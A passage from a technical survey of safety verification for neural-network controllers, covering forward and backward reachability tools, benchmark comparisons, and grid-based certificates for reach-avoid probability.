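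They ran five other tools on the same equations. CORA and immrax, which is based on interval analysis, already had a discrete-time mode. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN bounds on the controller with Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the motion, needed changes to its source code. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify turn the closed loop into optimisation problems in which some variables are whole numbers. They accept only ReLU controllers and supported four of the 12 instances.

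CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA eight, Immrax seven, and the other tools four each. Four specifications are false in discrete time, and a tool was counted as solving those if it computed the reachable sets. Excluding them, CLIPPER certified six instances and CORA five.

The table lists the eight instances whose specifications Akinwande and colleagues treat as true. Times are in seconds, a dash means no proof, and "n/s" means not supported.

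| Instance | Variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Cart on a spring (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | – | – | n/s |
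| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | n/s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | n/s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | n/s |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation instances, where the reachable set turns with the vehicle's heading. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably due to the wrapping effect, because CLIPPER returns each set as a box and has to split more often to compensate. CORA also had the smallest final set on six instances, while CLIPPER had the smallest on two.

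The certificate for TORA 1 is inconsistent with the published settings. The property requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2, and the appendix lists a time step of one second. With that step, the position is below −2.3 at the third step from every allowed start, whatever the controller does, so no sound tool could prove the property. Five tools reported a proof, so the actual runs may have used a shorter step.

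### The same systems in continuous time

In the 2025 competition, however, CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 11 of these 12 instances, with ten proofs and one counterexample, for an airplane controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) records the same verdicts a year later. CROWN-Reach produced only one certificate in the discrete-time comparison, so that comparison is a poor guide to what the tools can do in their usual setting.

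No compared tool solved the quadrotor in discrete time, but some tools have solved it in continuous time. The controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds and hold it there. The three position and three velocity components can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved that the controller does this in 2026, taking 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six ranges were 100 times narrower. Forward sets can therefore handle the quadrotor's twelve variables, at least with a small controller and only six uncertain starting values.

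No tool has verified the docking task in either setting. The task requires the spacecraft to stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations look stable, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that its reachable set "explodes over time". Both competition reports attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. A narrow margin probably adds to it, since the fastest allowed start at the closest corner has a speed of 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach can prove the property when the starting velocities cover half the range, which leaves a much wider margin.

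Some differences between the continuous-time and discrete-time settings come from the systems themselves. An undamped spring oscillates with constant amplitude, but each Euler step of half a second increases that amplitude by 12%, which triples it in ten steps. Two further cart-on-a-spring instances use this step size, and their goal specifications hold in continuous time but fail in discrete time.

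A certificate applies only to the timing model used to prove it. In one example, an inverted pendulum's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. Three tools in the 2026 competition used this model and proved that the pendulum stays within the required angles. Immrax modeled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation. The specification also fails with Euler steps.

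Training can matter as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. In 2026, CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

Sasaki and colleagues found almost no change in the set of solved problems since 2025. All the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Long runs remain difficult even for small systems. For example, a cart that balances a pole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps in total. CORA proved the specification only after shrinking each side of the starting region to 40% of its original length.

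### Probabilities and other starting states

A forward set records which states are possible but not how likely they are, so the proof fails even if only one trajectory in a million hits an obstacle.

Gaussian noise causes a further problem because it is unbounded, so no finite box contains every possible next state. A verifier can truncate the noise and account for the probability of the values it excludes. With four state variables and 50 steps, for example, there are 200 noise values, and all of them stay within four standard deviations with probability at least 0.987. If the boxes certify every such run, 0.987 is a sound lower bound on the probability of success. But if one box touches the obstacle, the bound is 0, even if the true probability is 0.95. Dividing the noise into cases would allow bounds in between, but even two cases per step make $2^{50}$ sequences.

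A forward proof also covers only the starting region that the verifier chose. To check the whole state space for safety, the verifier has to divide it into cells and follow each one separately. Akinwande and colleagues did this for the image-based car controller mentioned above, which has to stop the car before an obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed, and a generator network supplies the images. Of 10,000 cells, the earlier work had left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER ran on these for 120 GPU-hours and proved 1,116 of them safe. For 1,105 of those, it was enough to show that drag alone would stop the car in time, even if the controller never braked. Only the other 11 proofs relied on bounding the network.

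## Tracing a target set backward in time

Instead of following the system from its start, a verifier can begin with the obstacle or the goal and work out which states lead there. One such computation covers all starting states, so there is no need to follow thousands of cells one by one. With $F$ again standing for one step of the closed loop, the backprojection set of a target $T$ for $t$ steps is

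$$P_{-t}(T) = \{x : F^t(x) \in T\},$$

where $F^t$ means $t$ steps in a row. If the target is an obstacle, a starting region is safe up to the horizon $N$ when it overlaps none of the sets $P_0, P_{-1}, \dots, P_{-N}$. If the target is the goal, each starting state has to lie in at least one of them. To rule out collisions on the way to the goal, the verifier removes the unsafe states from each set before stepping back again.

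A verifier can use backprojection sets to prove arrival even when trajectories arrive at different steps. For the objects that move 0.3 to the right at each step and a goal of $[3, 3.5]$, the backprojection sets for eight, nine and ten steps are $[0.6, 1.1]$, $[0.3, 0.8]$ and $[0, 0.5]$. Together they cover the starting region $[0, 1]$, so the verifier doesn't have to split it.

### Working around the missing inverse

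A verifier cannot simply run the network in reverse, because ReLUs and some weight matrices have no inverse. The inputs that lead to a target set can also form several separate pieces. In the absolute-value network, for example, outputs between ½ and 1 come from two intervals of inputs, $[-1, -\tfrac12]$ and $[\tfrac12, 1]$. For a larger network, the number of pieces can be enormous. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula, so they give a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

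The 2022 algorithm of Rober and colleagues never inverts the network. It applies to linear equations of motion with known limits on the action, and takes one step back as follows:

1. Ignore the network, and find the smallest box containing every state from which some allowed action leads into the target.
2. Run CROWN over this box to enclose the policy between two linear functions of the state.
3. Within the box, find the smallest box containing every state from which some action between these two functions leads into the target.

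The first and third stages use linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear function under linear constraints. Each face of a box needs one program, so an $n$-dimensional box needs $2n$. The final box becomes the target for the step before. To tighten the policy bounds, the verifier can cut the first box into $r$ pieces and treat each separately. The third stage then takes $2nrN$ programs over $N$ steps. This number grows linearly with $n$ if $r$ stays fixed, but $r$ often has to grow quickly with $n$.

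Suppose the state is a single number with $x' = x + u$, the action $u$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and the target is $[3, 4]$. Each state between $3 - 1$ and $4 + 1$ has an allowed action that leads into the target, so the first stage gives $[2, 5]$. If CROWN then shows that the policy lies between $-0.2x$ and $-0.1x$ on this interval, the next state lies between $0.8x$ and $0.9x$.

For an obstacle, the backward set must include every state $x$ whose range of next states, $[0.8x, 0.9x]$, overlaps the target $[3, 4]$. This requires $0.9x \ge 3$ and $0.8x \le 4$, which gives the outer set $[3.33, 5]$. For a goal, the whole range must lie inside the target. This requires $0.8x \ge 3$ and $0.9x \le 4$, which gives the inner set $[3.75, 4.44]$. The state 3.5 belongs only to the outer set because its next state lies between 2.80 and 3.15, a range that is only partly inside the target.

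### How the error builds up

Suppose the policy is actually $u = -0.15x$, and the same two bounds hold over the larger regions that come up further back. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps before the target | Outer set | True set | Inner set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3.33, 5.00] | [3.53, 4.71] | [3.75, 4.44] |
| 2 | [3.70, 6.00] | [4.15, 5.54] | [4.69, 4.94] |
| 3 | [4.12, 7.00] | [4.88, 6.51] | empty |

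The outer set is 1.4 times as wide as the true set after one step and 1.8 times as wide after three, because each new target already includes states that miss the original one. The inner set loses states at both ends and is empty at the third step, where a state would have to satisfy both $x \ge 5.86$ and $x \le 5.49$, even though the true set is wider than the original target.

With a single state variable, all of this error comes from the policy bounds and the action limits. The wrapping effect adds more error when there are several variables, as it does in the forward direction.

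### An obstacle with a way round on both sides

Rober and colleagues test collision avoidance with a robot that moves in a plane and whose policy chooses its velocity. The obstacle is a square extending from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on 100,000 examples to steer around the obstacle. The robot starts in a square of side 1 centred at $(-5, 0)$, from which trajectories pass the obstacle on both sides.

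Forward analysis over nine steps took 0.5 seconds but failed because its convex sets also covered the obstacle between the two routes. Backward analysis succeeded in 2.35 seconds. Forward analysis also worked when the robot started higher up, so that every trajectory passed above the obstacle.

Rober and colleagues argue that splitting the starting square would make the forward proof work only if the split followed the network's decision boundary exactly. This claim is slightly too strong for a fixed number of steps, because a small enough piece cannot spread to both sides within those steps. However, the pieces near the boundary might have to be tiny.

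They also trained a faulty policy that steers the robot into the obstacle from some states. For this policy, the outer sets for five and six steps overlapped the starting region, so the algorithm correctly gave no certificate.

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, repeated the test with a network that outputs a speed and a heading, which makes the equations of motion nonlinear. The robot was again safe, but the outer sets stretched far to the right of the obstacle because of how the designers had represented angles. The correct heading was close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to $2\pi$ just below it, although these are nearly the same direction. A continuous network must also output the values in between, including $\pi$, which sends a robot on the right straight at the obstacle. If the designers had measured angles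 from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the problem would have appeared on the left, where the robot starts.

### Adding the later steps, and cutting where it helps

The step-by-step algorithm includes any state that leads into the next box, even if it lands in a corner of that box from which no trajectory reaches the target. HyBReach-LP, from the same paper, adds constraints for all later steps to each linear program, so the trajectory must pass through every later box and obey the policy bounds at each step until it reaches the target.

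Rober and colleagues compared the versions on a double integrator whose controller has two hidden layers of five neurons. They measured the error at the last step as the computed box's excess area divided by the area of the tightest box around the true set. The step-by-step algorithm had an error of 24.5, so its box had 25.5 times the area of the tightest one. HyBReach-LP reduced the error to 4.68 in about the same time, 0.84 seconds. A slower variant, which computes all the boxes first and then bounds the policy again over these smaller regions, reduced it to 2.97 in 1.43 seconds.

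The paper also changes how the verifier cuts the first-stage box. The algorithm estimates where the true set lies by simulating runs from random states, then cuts the pieces that extend furthest beyond it. For a linear quadrotor model with six state variables, a proof using equal pieces required five along each variable, or 15,625 in total, and took 3,796 seconds. Solving the linear programs more efficiently reduced the time to 1,365 seconds, and guided cuts reduced it to 28 seconds.

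The quadrotor proof needed only one step back because the first outer set lay entirely inside the obstacle. If a trajectory entered the obstacle from outside, its last state before entry would have to be in the outer set. That set contains no states outside the obstacle, so a quadrotor that starts outside can never enter, as long as it stays within the operating region the proof assumes.

### Using the target to tighten the bounds

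The first-stage box is computed without the network, so it is often much larger than the true set, and CROWN's linear bounds are loose over such a large region. DRIP, by Everett and colleagues, bounds the policy again over the new outer set and repeats this several times. In the scalar example, the second round would bound the policy over $[3.33, 5]$ instead of $[2, 5]$. If this tightened the policy bounds to $-0.18x$ and $-0.12x$, the outer set would shrink to $[3.41, 4.88]$.

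DRIP also replaces most of the linear programs with direct formulas. It bounds the whole closed loop and turns each face of the target into a face of the outer set, as when the target's limit $x' \le 4$ became $0.8x \le 4$ in the example. The resulting polytope can follow a tilted set more closely than a box can. On the double integrator, DRIP took about 0.3 seconds, and its error was 371 times smaller than the step-by-step algorithm's. With 15 rounds of refinement, it verified that the robot on the plane cannot hit the obstacle from any starting state outside it.

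However, the polytopes can become complicated, because each round can add as many faces as the current target has. With two state variables and five rounds per step, there can be up to 24 faces after one step and 15,624 after five. Everett and colleagues did not need to simplify the polytopes in their tests, but they note that a verifier could enclose them in boxes to stop the growth.

INVPROP, from Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, brings the target into bound propagation itself. It uses a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$, much as β-CROWN does for split neurons. In the scalar example, a state that leads into the target satisfies $3 - x' \le 0$. Adding $\gamma(3 - x')$ to $x$ can therefore only lower it, and since $x' \le 0.9x$,

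$$x \;\ge\; x + \gamma(3 - x') \;\ge\; x + \gamma(3 - 0.9x).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1/0.9$ cancels the $x$ terms on the right and leaves $x \ge 3.33$, which is the lower end of the outer set. Finding this bound does not require a linear programming solver.

INVPROP applies the same idea to the hidden neurons. Restricting the output to the target narrows their ranges, which brings the lines that bound each ReLU closer to it. Each layer's ranges now depend on the layers after it as well as those before it, so INVPROP makes repeated passes. In a test ten steps back from the target, these passes reduced the volume of the outer set by a factor of about 10,000. Kotha and colleagues report bounds 2,500 times tighter than the previous best for the double integrator, in 40% of the time. For the six-variable quadrotor, the bounds were 257 times tighter and took less than a third of the time. These factors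 do not show whether INVPROP is better than DRIP, because the two papers use different baselines and numbers of steps. The α,β-CROWN verifier now includes INVPROP.

### Exact sets, at a price

Hybrid zonotopes can represent a backprojection set exactly, even if it is nonconvex or disconnected. They extend ordinary zonotopes with linear constraints and binary variables. One binary variable is enough to describe the two-piece graph of an unstable ReLU. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses them for systems with neural network controllers.

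*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one time step to the next. One recurrent network models the system and another controls it. The method builds the set of all pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ of a first state and the state it leads to at time $t$. Keeping only the pairs with $x_t$ in the target gives the backward set, and keeping only those with $x_1$ in the starting region gives the forward set.

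Each unstable ReLU adds a switch, four continuous variables and three constraints, and the number of unstable ReLUs tends to rise with time. In a test with two carts joined by springs and dampers, described by four state variables, the number rose from three at the second state to nine at the fifth. Checking whether an exact set touches an obstacle requires a mixed-integer program, whose worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches. To limit this time, the user can set a maximum number of switches. The method then keeps the exact graph for the ReLUs whose triangle relaxations have the largest area and uses the triangles for the others. The sets remain sound but become looser. The paper gives no running times, so the test does not show how far the exact method scales.

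Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward sets for proving safety, because a backward computation has to cover the whole operating region, while a forward one covers only the starting region. They recommend backward sets when a safety proof fails. An exact backward set contains every starting state that leads into the obstacle, and running the system from these states shows each unsafe trajectory.

### A collision found by searching backward

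ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that gives turn instructions to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. An early prototype stored its decisions in a large table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backward from collisions to see whether any encounter could lead to one.

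Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can evaluate it on each one. Rober and colleagues object that the rounding changes the network's behaviour and that the method cannot handle continuous outputs. The second limitation does not affect ACAS Xu, which chooses from a handful of turn commands. Because of the rounding, however, a collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks also failed to prevent a collision, even though the other aircraft flew straight.

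### Meeting in the middle

Forward sets get looser with each step away from the start, and backward sets with each step away from the target. FABRIC, by Akinwande and colleagues, therefore covers the first part of the horizon forward and the rest backward. To prove that the system avoids an obstacle, FABRIC checks that every forward box misses the obstacle and that the last box also misses all the obstacle's outer backward sets. To prove that the system reaches the goal, it checks that the last forward box lies inside one of the goal's inner backward sets.

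For the outer sets, FABRIC uses mixed-integer programs to extend DRIP's repeated refinement to nonlinear equations of motion. On an aircraft attitude benchmark with six state variables, the outer set five steps back had a volume of 125, over 2,900 times smaller than the set from an earlier mixed-integer method, which often ran out of time. It was still about 290,000 times the volume of the avoid set, or roughly eight times its width along each variable. Some of this growth may be real, since a controller can bring many states together.

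The best overall method for inner sets samples states from an outer set, keeps those that provably reach the goal, and fits a large candidate box inside their convex hull. A forward computation must then confirm that the whole box leads into the goal. The best sets five steps back had volumes of 0.016 to 0.034 for the unicycle and about 0.0007 for the attitude benchmark, compared with a volume of 1 for each goal. The only earlier tool for nonlinear systems, from *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026), found larger sets for the cart on a spring but no usable ones for the other two systems. Akinwande and colleagues got these results from their own reimplementation of the tool.

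The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controller of each system.

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A single forward run can settle both properties, so a fair comparison adds the last two columns together. By that measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle, but took twice as long on attitude control and almost eight times as long on the cart. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand and kept it small because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one.

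The outer sets also cover only states inside the chosen operating region. In the published unicycle settings, this region limits the speed to 1, but the car starts at 1.5, so the avoidance proof is valid only if the car has slowed to a speed within the region by step 47, where the forward and backward sets meet.

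## The backward recursion for reach-avoid probability

Backward sets give a yes-or-no answer for each state, which is too strict when the dynamics are random. Under unbounded Gaussian noise, no state outside a bounded goal is certain to reach it, so the goal's inner backward sets are empty. A backward computation can avoid this problem by tracking a probability for each state instead of a set of states.

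### The exact recursion

The value functions $V_N, V_{N-1}, \dots, V_0$ start at the final time:

$$V_N(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in G \\ \int V_{k+1}(x')\, p_k(x' \mid x)\, dx' & \text{if } x \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_k(x' \mid x)$ is the probability density of the next state $x'$ when the policy acts in state $x$ at time $k$. The integral is therefore the expected value of $V_{k+1}$ at the next state.

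By induction, $V_k(x)$ is the probability of success from state $x$ at time $k$, where success means that the system enters $G$ by time $N$ and stays in $S$ until it does. At time $N$ no steps remain, so the system succeeds only if it is already in $G$. If $V_{k+1}$ is correct for every state, then so is $V_k$. A system in $G$ at time $k$ has already succeeded, and a system outside both sets has already failed. A system in $S$ succeeds exactly when the rest of its trajectory, starting from the next state $x'$, succeeds. This has probability $V_{k+1}(x')$, and averaging over $x'$ gives the integral. $V_0(x)$ is therefore the reach-avoid probability from $x$. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) gives this recursion for general Markov processes with a fixed policy, and Wicker and colleagues prove it for Bayesian neural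 networks.

The argument for states in $S$ needs the Markov property, which means that, given the current state, the future does not depend on the past. Without it, the chance of success from $x'$ could depend on how the system got there, so the single number $V_{k+1}(x')$ could not describe it. A Bayesian network has this property if every step uses freshly drawn weights.

Suppose instead that one draw governs the whole trajectory. The posterior puts probability ½ on a network that leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 into an obstacle. It puts the other ½ on a network that leads from state 1 into the obstacle and from state 2 to the goal. The recursion gives state 2 a value of ½ and state 1 a value of ¼. But a system that starts in state 1 never reaches the goal, because the only network that takes it to state 2 then takes it into the obstacle. The recursion's value for state 1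 is therefore too high, and a lower bound on that value could exceed the true probability.

Written out in full, the recursion computes

$$V_0(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_G(x_j) \prod_{i=0}^{j-1} \mathbf{1}_S(x_i)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $G$ and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if the system was in $S$ at every step before $j$. Ordinary planning problems add up a reward for each step, often with less weight on later ones. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that this difference, together with the finite horizon, rules out some approximation methods developed for those problems.

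### One certified value per cell

For a Bayesian network, the density in the integral is itself an average over all weights $w$:

$$p_k(x' \mid x) = \int \mathcal{N}\bigl(x' \mid f^w(x, u), \sigma^2 I\bigr)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw.$$

The first factor is the density of Gaussian noise around the network's output, and the second is the posterior. The main point-mass model has six inputs, 50 hidden neurons and four outputs, which makes 554 weights and biases to integrate over. Sampling a few hundred networks from the posterior can turn this integral into a sum, but $V_{k+1}$ still has no usable formula, because each step back puts another copy of the network inside the integral. The recursion also needs the value of $V_{k+1}$ at infinitely many states. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) note in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that even for simple linear systems with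 noise, the exact probability of staying safe is generally infeasible to compute.

A guarantee needs only a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls any function that provides one a "reach-avoid probability certificate". The grid method builds a certificate by dividing $S$ and $G$ into cells and computing a single certified value $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$, which must be at most $V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell.

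A cell inside $G$ has the value 1 at every time. A cell that crosses the boundary of $G$ or $S$ gets 0, and so does everything outside the two sets. For a cell $q$ inside $S$, the verifier looks for events $E_i$ with two properties. From every state in $q$, the event has probability at least $p_i$, and whenever it occurs, the next state lies in one of the cells in a known set $C_i$. An event can be a range of noise values or, for a Bayesian network, a set of weights combined with a range of noise values. No two events may overlap. The certified value is then

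$$K_N(q) = 0, \qquad K_k(q) = \sum_i p_i\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \min_{q' \in C_i} K_{k+1}(q').$$

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) derives this formula for noise with a known distribution. Wicker and colleagues use a variant that groups the landing cells by value. They choose levels $0 = v_0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le 1$, bound the probability of landing in cells with values between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$, and multiply that bound by $v_{i-1}$. Rounding each cell's value down to $v_{i-1}$ makes the final bound slightly looser.

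### Why the certified values are sound

The claim is that $K_k(q) \le V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in $q$. At time $N$ this is true because only cells inside $G$ have the value 1. Now assume it for time $k+1$, and take any state $x$ in a cell $q$ inside $S$. With $P_x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ for probabilities and averages over one step from $x$,

$$\begin{aligned} V_k(x) &= \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[V_{k+1}(x')\bigr] \\ &\ge \sum_i \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[V_{k+1}(x')\,\mathbf{1}_{E_i}\bigr] && \text{(uncounted probability valued at zero)} \\ &\ge \sum_i P_x(E_i)\, m_i && \text{(worst landing point)} \\ &\ge \sum_i p_i\, m_i = K_k(q) && \text{(worst state in the cell)} \end{aligned}$$

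Dropping the outcomes that belong to none of the events cannot raise the average, since $V_{k+1}$ is never negative. When event $i$ occurs, the system lands somewhere in $C_i$. By the induction assumption, the true value there is at least the certified value of the landing cell, which is at least $m_i$. The event's probability may vary with $x$, but $p_i$ bounds it from below for every $x$ in the cell.

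The proof also shows why the events must not overlap. If two events with probability 0.6 each overlapped, adding their probabilities would give 1.2. The last lines of the proof published by Wicker and colleagues contain $v_i$ where it should be $v_{i-1}$. Their recursion itself uses $v_{i-1}$, so the theorem still holds.

Both recursions are monotone, meaning that lowering the values at time $k+1$ never raises those at time $k$. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, note that for safety alone, the usual recursion computes the probability of leaving the safe set, so its values need upper bounds rather than lower ones. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove these upper bounds the same way, using the highest value in each cell instead of the lowest.

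### Two cells and a goal

Consider two cells, A and B, outside the goal $G$. From any state in A, at least 0.9 of the probability lands in $G$. From any state in B, at least 0.8 lands in A and at least 0.1 lands in B. The verifier's bounds don't show where the remaining 0.1 lands in either case.

With one step left, A has a certified value of 0.9 and B has a value of 0, because A and B both have value 0 at the final time. With two steps left, B's value is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.72$. With three steps left, it is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.792$.

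| Steps left | Certified value of A | Certified value of B | True value of B if the missing 0.1 stays in its cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.792 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7992 | 0.9864 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

The limit solves $K = 0.72 + 0.1K$, which gives $K = 0.8$. In the last column, the missing probability does no harm because a system that fails to leave its cell can still leave at a later step, and it eventually succeeds. If the missing probability leads into an obstacle instead, the certified values are exact. The same one-step bounds hold in both cases, so the verifier cannot prove more than 0.8 from them, however many steps it adds.

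### How losses multiply

B's limit is the product of two lower bounds, $0.8 / (1 - 0.1) \approx 0.889$ on the probability of eventually moving from B to A, and 0.9 on the probability of reaching the goal from A. If a chain of cells leads to B, and each provably moves to the next with probability at least 0.9, each cell multiplies the bound by another 0.9. After 50 cells, the combined factor is 0.005. If the true probability of each move is 0.99, the true factor is 0.61. The verifier underestimates each move by only 0.09, but after 50 moves its guarantee is more than 100 times too small. To keep the combined factor at 0.9 over 50 moves, it would have to prove a probability of about 0.998 for each.

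Part of this loss can come from the method's settings. Wicker and colleagues count only noise values below a cutoff, and the noise in each state variable falls below it with probability 0.99. For the four variables of the point mass, this multiplies the certified value by at most $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$ per step. A cell ten steps from the goal therefore cannot get a bound above 0.67, even if the network predicts the motion perfectly.

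The recursion also loses precision because it assumes the worst state again whenever the system enters a new cell. For example, the probability of reaching the goal may be 0.9 in only one corner of A, while trajectories from B always enter a part of A where it is 0.95. With two steps left, B's true value is then at least $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, but the recursion still gives 0.72. Splitting A in two would recover the difference. Forward boxes lose precision for a similar reason.

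### What a bound of zero means

A small change to the chain can reduce B's value to zero. Suppose we use a looser enclosure of the same network and can prove only that at least 0.9 of the probability from B lands in A or B. The worst landing cell is now B itself. B's value is 0 at the final time, so it is also 0 at every earlier step. The system has not changed, so its true probability of success with three steps left is still at least 0.792.

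An upper bound helps distinguish such a zero from a real failure. The verifier can compute one by taking the highest value in each landing set and counting the missing probability as success. In the original chain with one step left, B's probability of success lies between 0 and 0.1, so failure is likely. With the looser enclosure and two or more steps left, the bounds are 0 and 1, which give no information.

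This can happen without any randomness. Objects that move 0.3 to the right at each step cannot jump over the goal $[3, 3.5]$, so every object that starts to its left reaches it given enough time. On a grid with cells of width 0.5, the cell $[2.5, 3]$ moves to $[2.8, 3.3]$, which overlaps both the goal and the cell itself. The values of this cell and all cells further left therefore stay at 0. With cells of width 0.1, each cell moves exactly onto another one, and the recursion gives the correct value of 1.

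In experiments by Wicker and colleagues (2021), the certified value was 0 directly behind an obstacle, although sampled trajectories from there reached the goal. In a 2023 test with a zigzag course, 81.5% of 500 simulated runs succeeded under a learned policy, but only 19.3% of cells had a positive bound. The bound averaged 0.189 over all cells, and therefore about 0.98 over the cells where it was positive, so the recursion proved near-certain success for some cells and nothing for the rest. The simulated success rate is not directly comparable with the certified figures, however, because 500 runs cannot cover every cell.

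### Losing track of where the probability goes

Each event in the formula has a set of cells that the system could land in. Storing a separate probability range for each cell loses this grouping, as an example from Gracia and Lahijanian shows. The noise falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 0.2. In the first range, the system lands in cell 1 or 2, in the second it lands in cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6 in the fifth.

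No cell is certain to receive any probability, so the lower bound for each cell is 0. The upper bounds are 0.2 for cells 1 and 6, which can each receive probability from one noise range, and 0.4 for the others. These bounds allow a distribution that puts 0.2 in cell 1 and 0.4 each in cells 2 and 3. The real system cannot produce this distribution, because the fifth noise range always leads to cell 5 or 6.

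Suppose the six cells have certified values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The next certified value depends on what the verifier keeps:

| Information kept | Certified value |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for each cell | 0 |
| Lower and upper bounds for each cell | 0.24 |
| The landing set of each noise range | 0.40 |

Gracia and Lahijanian tested the difference on a simulated unicycle with three state variables and 27,001 cells. They compared certified and simulated success from 100 randomly chosen cells, with 1,000 runs from each. With 37 noise ranges and separate bounds for each cell, the average certified bound was 0.048, although 86.6% of the runs succeeded. Keeping the landing sets raised the average bound to 0.411 on the same grid, and increasing the number of noise ranges to 101 raised it to 0.707. About 91% of the runs succeeded in both of these tests. Each method chose its own controller,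 so part of the first increase may reflect a better controller.

### Smaller cells

In smaller cells, the worst state and the worst landing point are closer to typical ones. For safety, Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the grid bound converges to the exact probability as the cells shrink, if the transition probabilities change smoothly with the state. If moving a state by a distance $d$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most $Ld$, cells of width $\delta$ add an error of at most $L\delta$ per step.

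They illustrate this with a random walk on a line, in which each step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The walk starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. From the worst starting point, it does so with probability 0.988. Cells of width 0.1 give a lower bound of about 0.75, and cells of width 0.02 give 0.975. Making the cells five times narrower thus reduces the error by a factor of about 18. For this noise $L$ is about 4, so the theorem allows an error of up to 0.8 with the narrower cells, far above the actual error of 0.013.

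Barrier certificates avoid the grid by bounding the recursion with one function over the whole state space. For safety, a common version requires a non-negative function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and whose expected value rises by no more than a set limit in one step. That limit must hold for the worst state in the whole safe set, whereas a grid uses the worst state in each cell. On the random walk, the best barrier certificate that Laurenti and Lahijanian tested gave a bound of 0.839.

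With a neural network in the loop, smaller cells may not be enough for convergence, because the proof assumes exact ranges for the transition probabilities and bound propagation gives only outer bounds on those ranges. Wicker and colleagues note that no certification method for Bayesian neural networks is both sound and complete, so their one-step probabilities always contain some error.

### Every starting cell in one sweep

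One pass from time $N$ to time 0 gives a guarantee for every cell in the grid. If the policy and the one-step bounds do not change with time, the values after $k < N$ backward steps are also guarantees for $k$-step runs. In that case, adding steps never lowers a value, because the goal cells keep the value 1 and the recursion is monotone. Once the values stop changing, they hold for all longer horizons.

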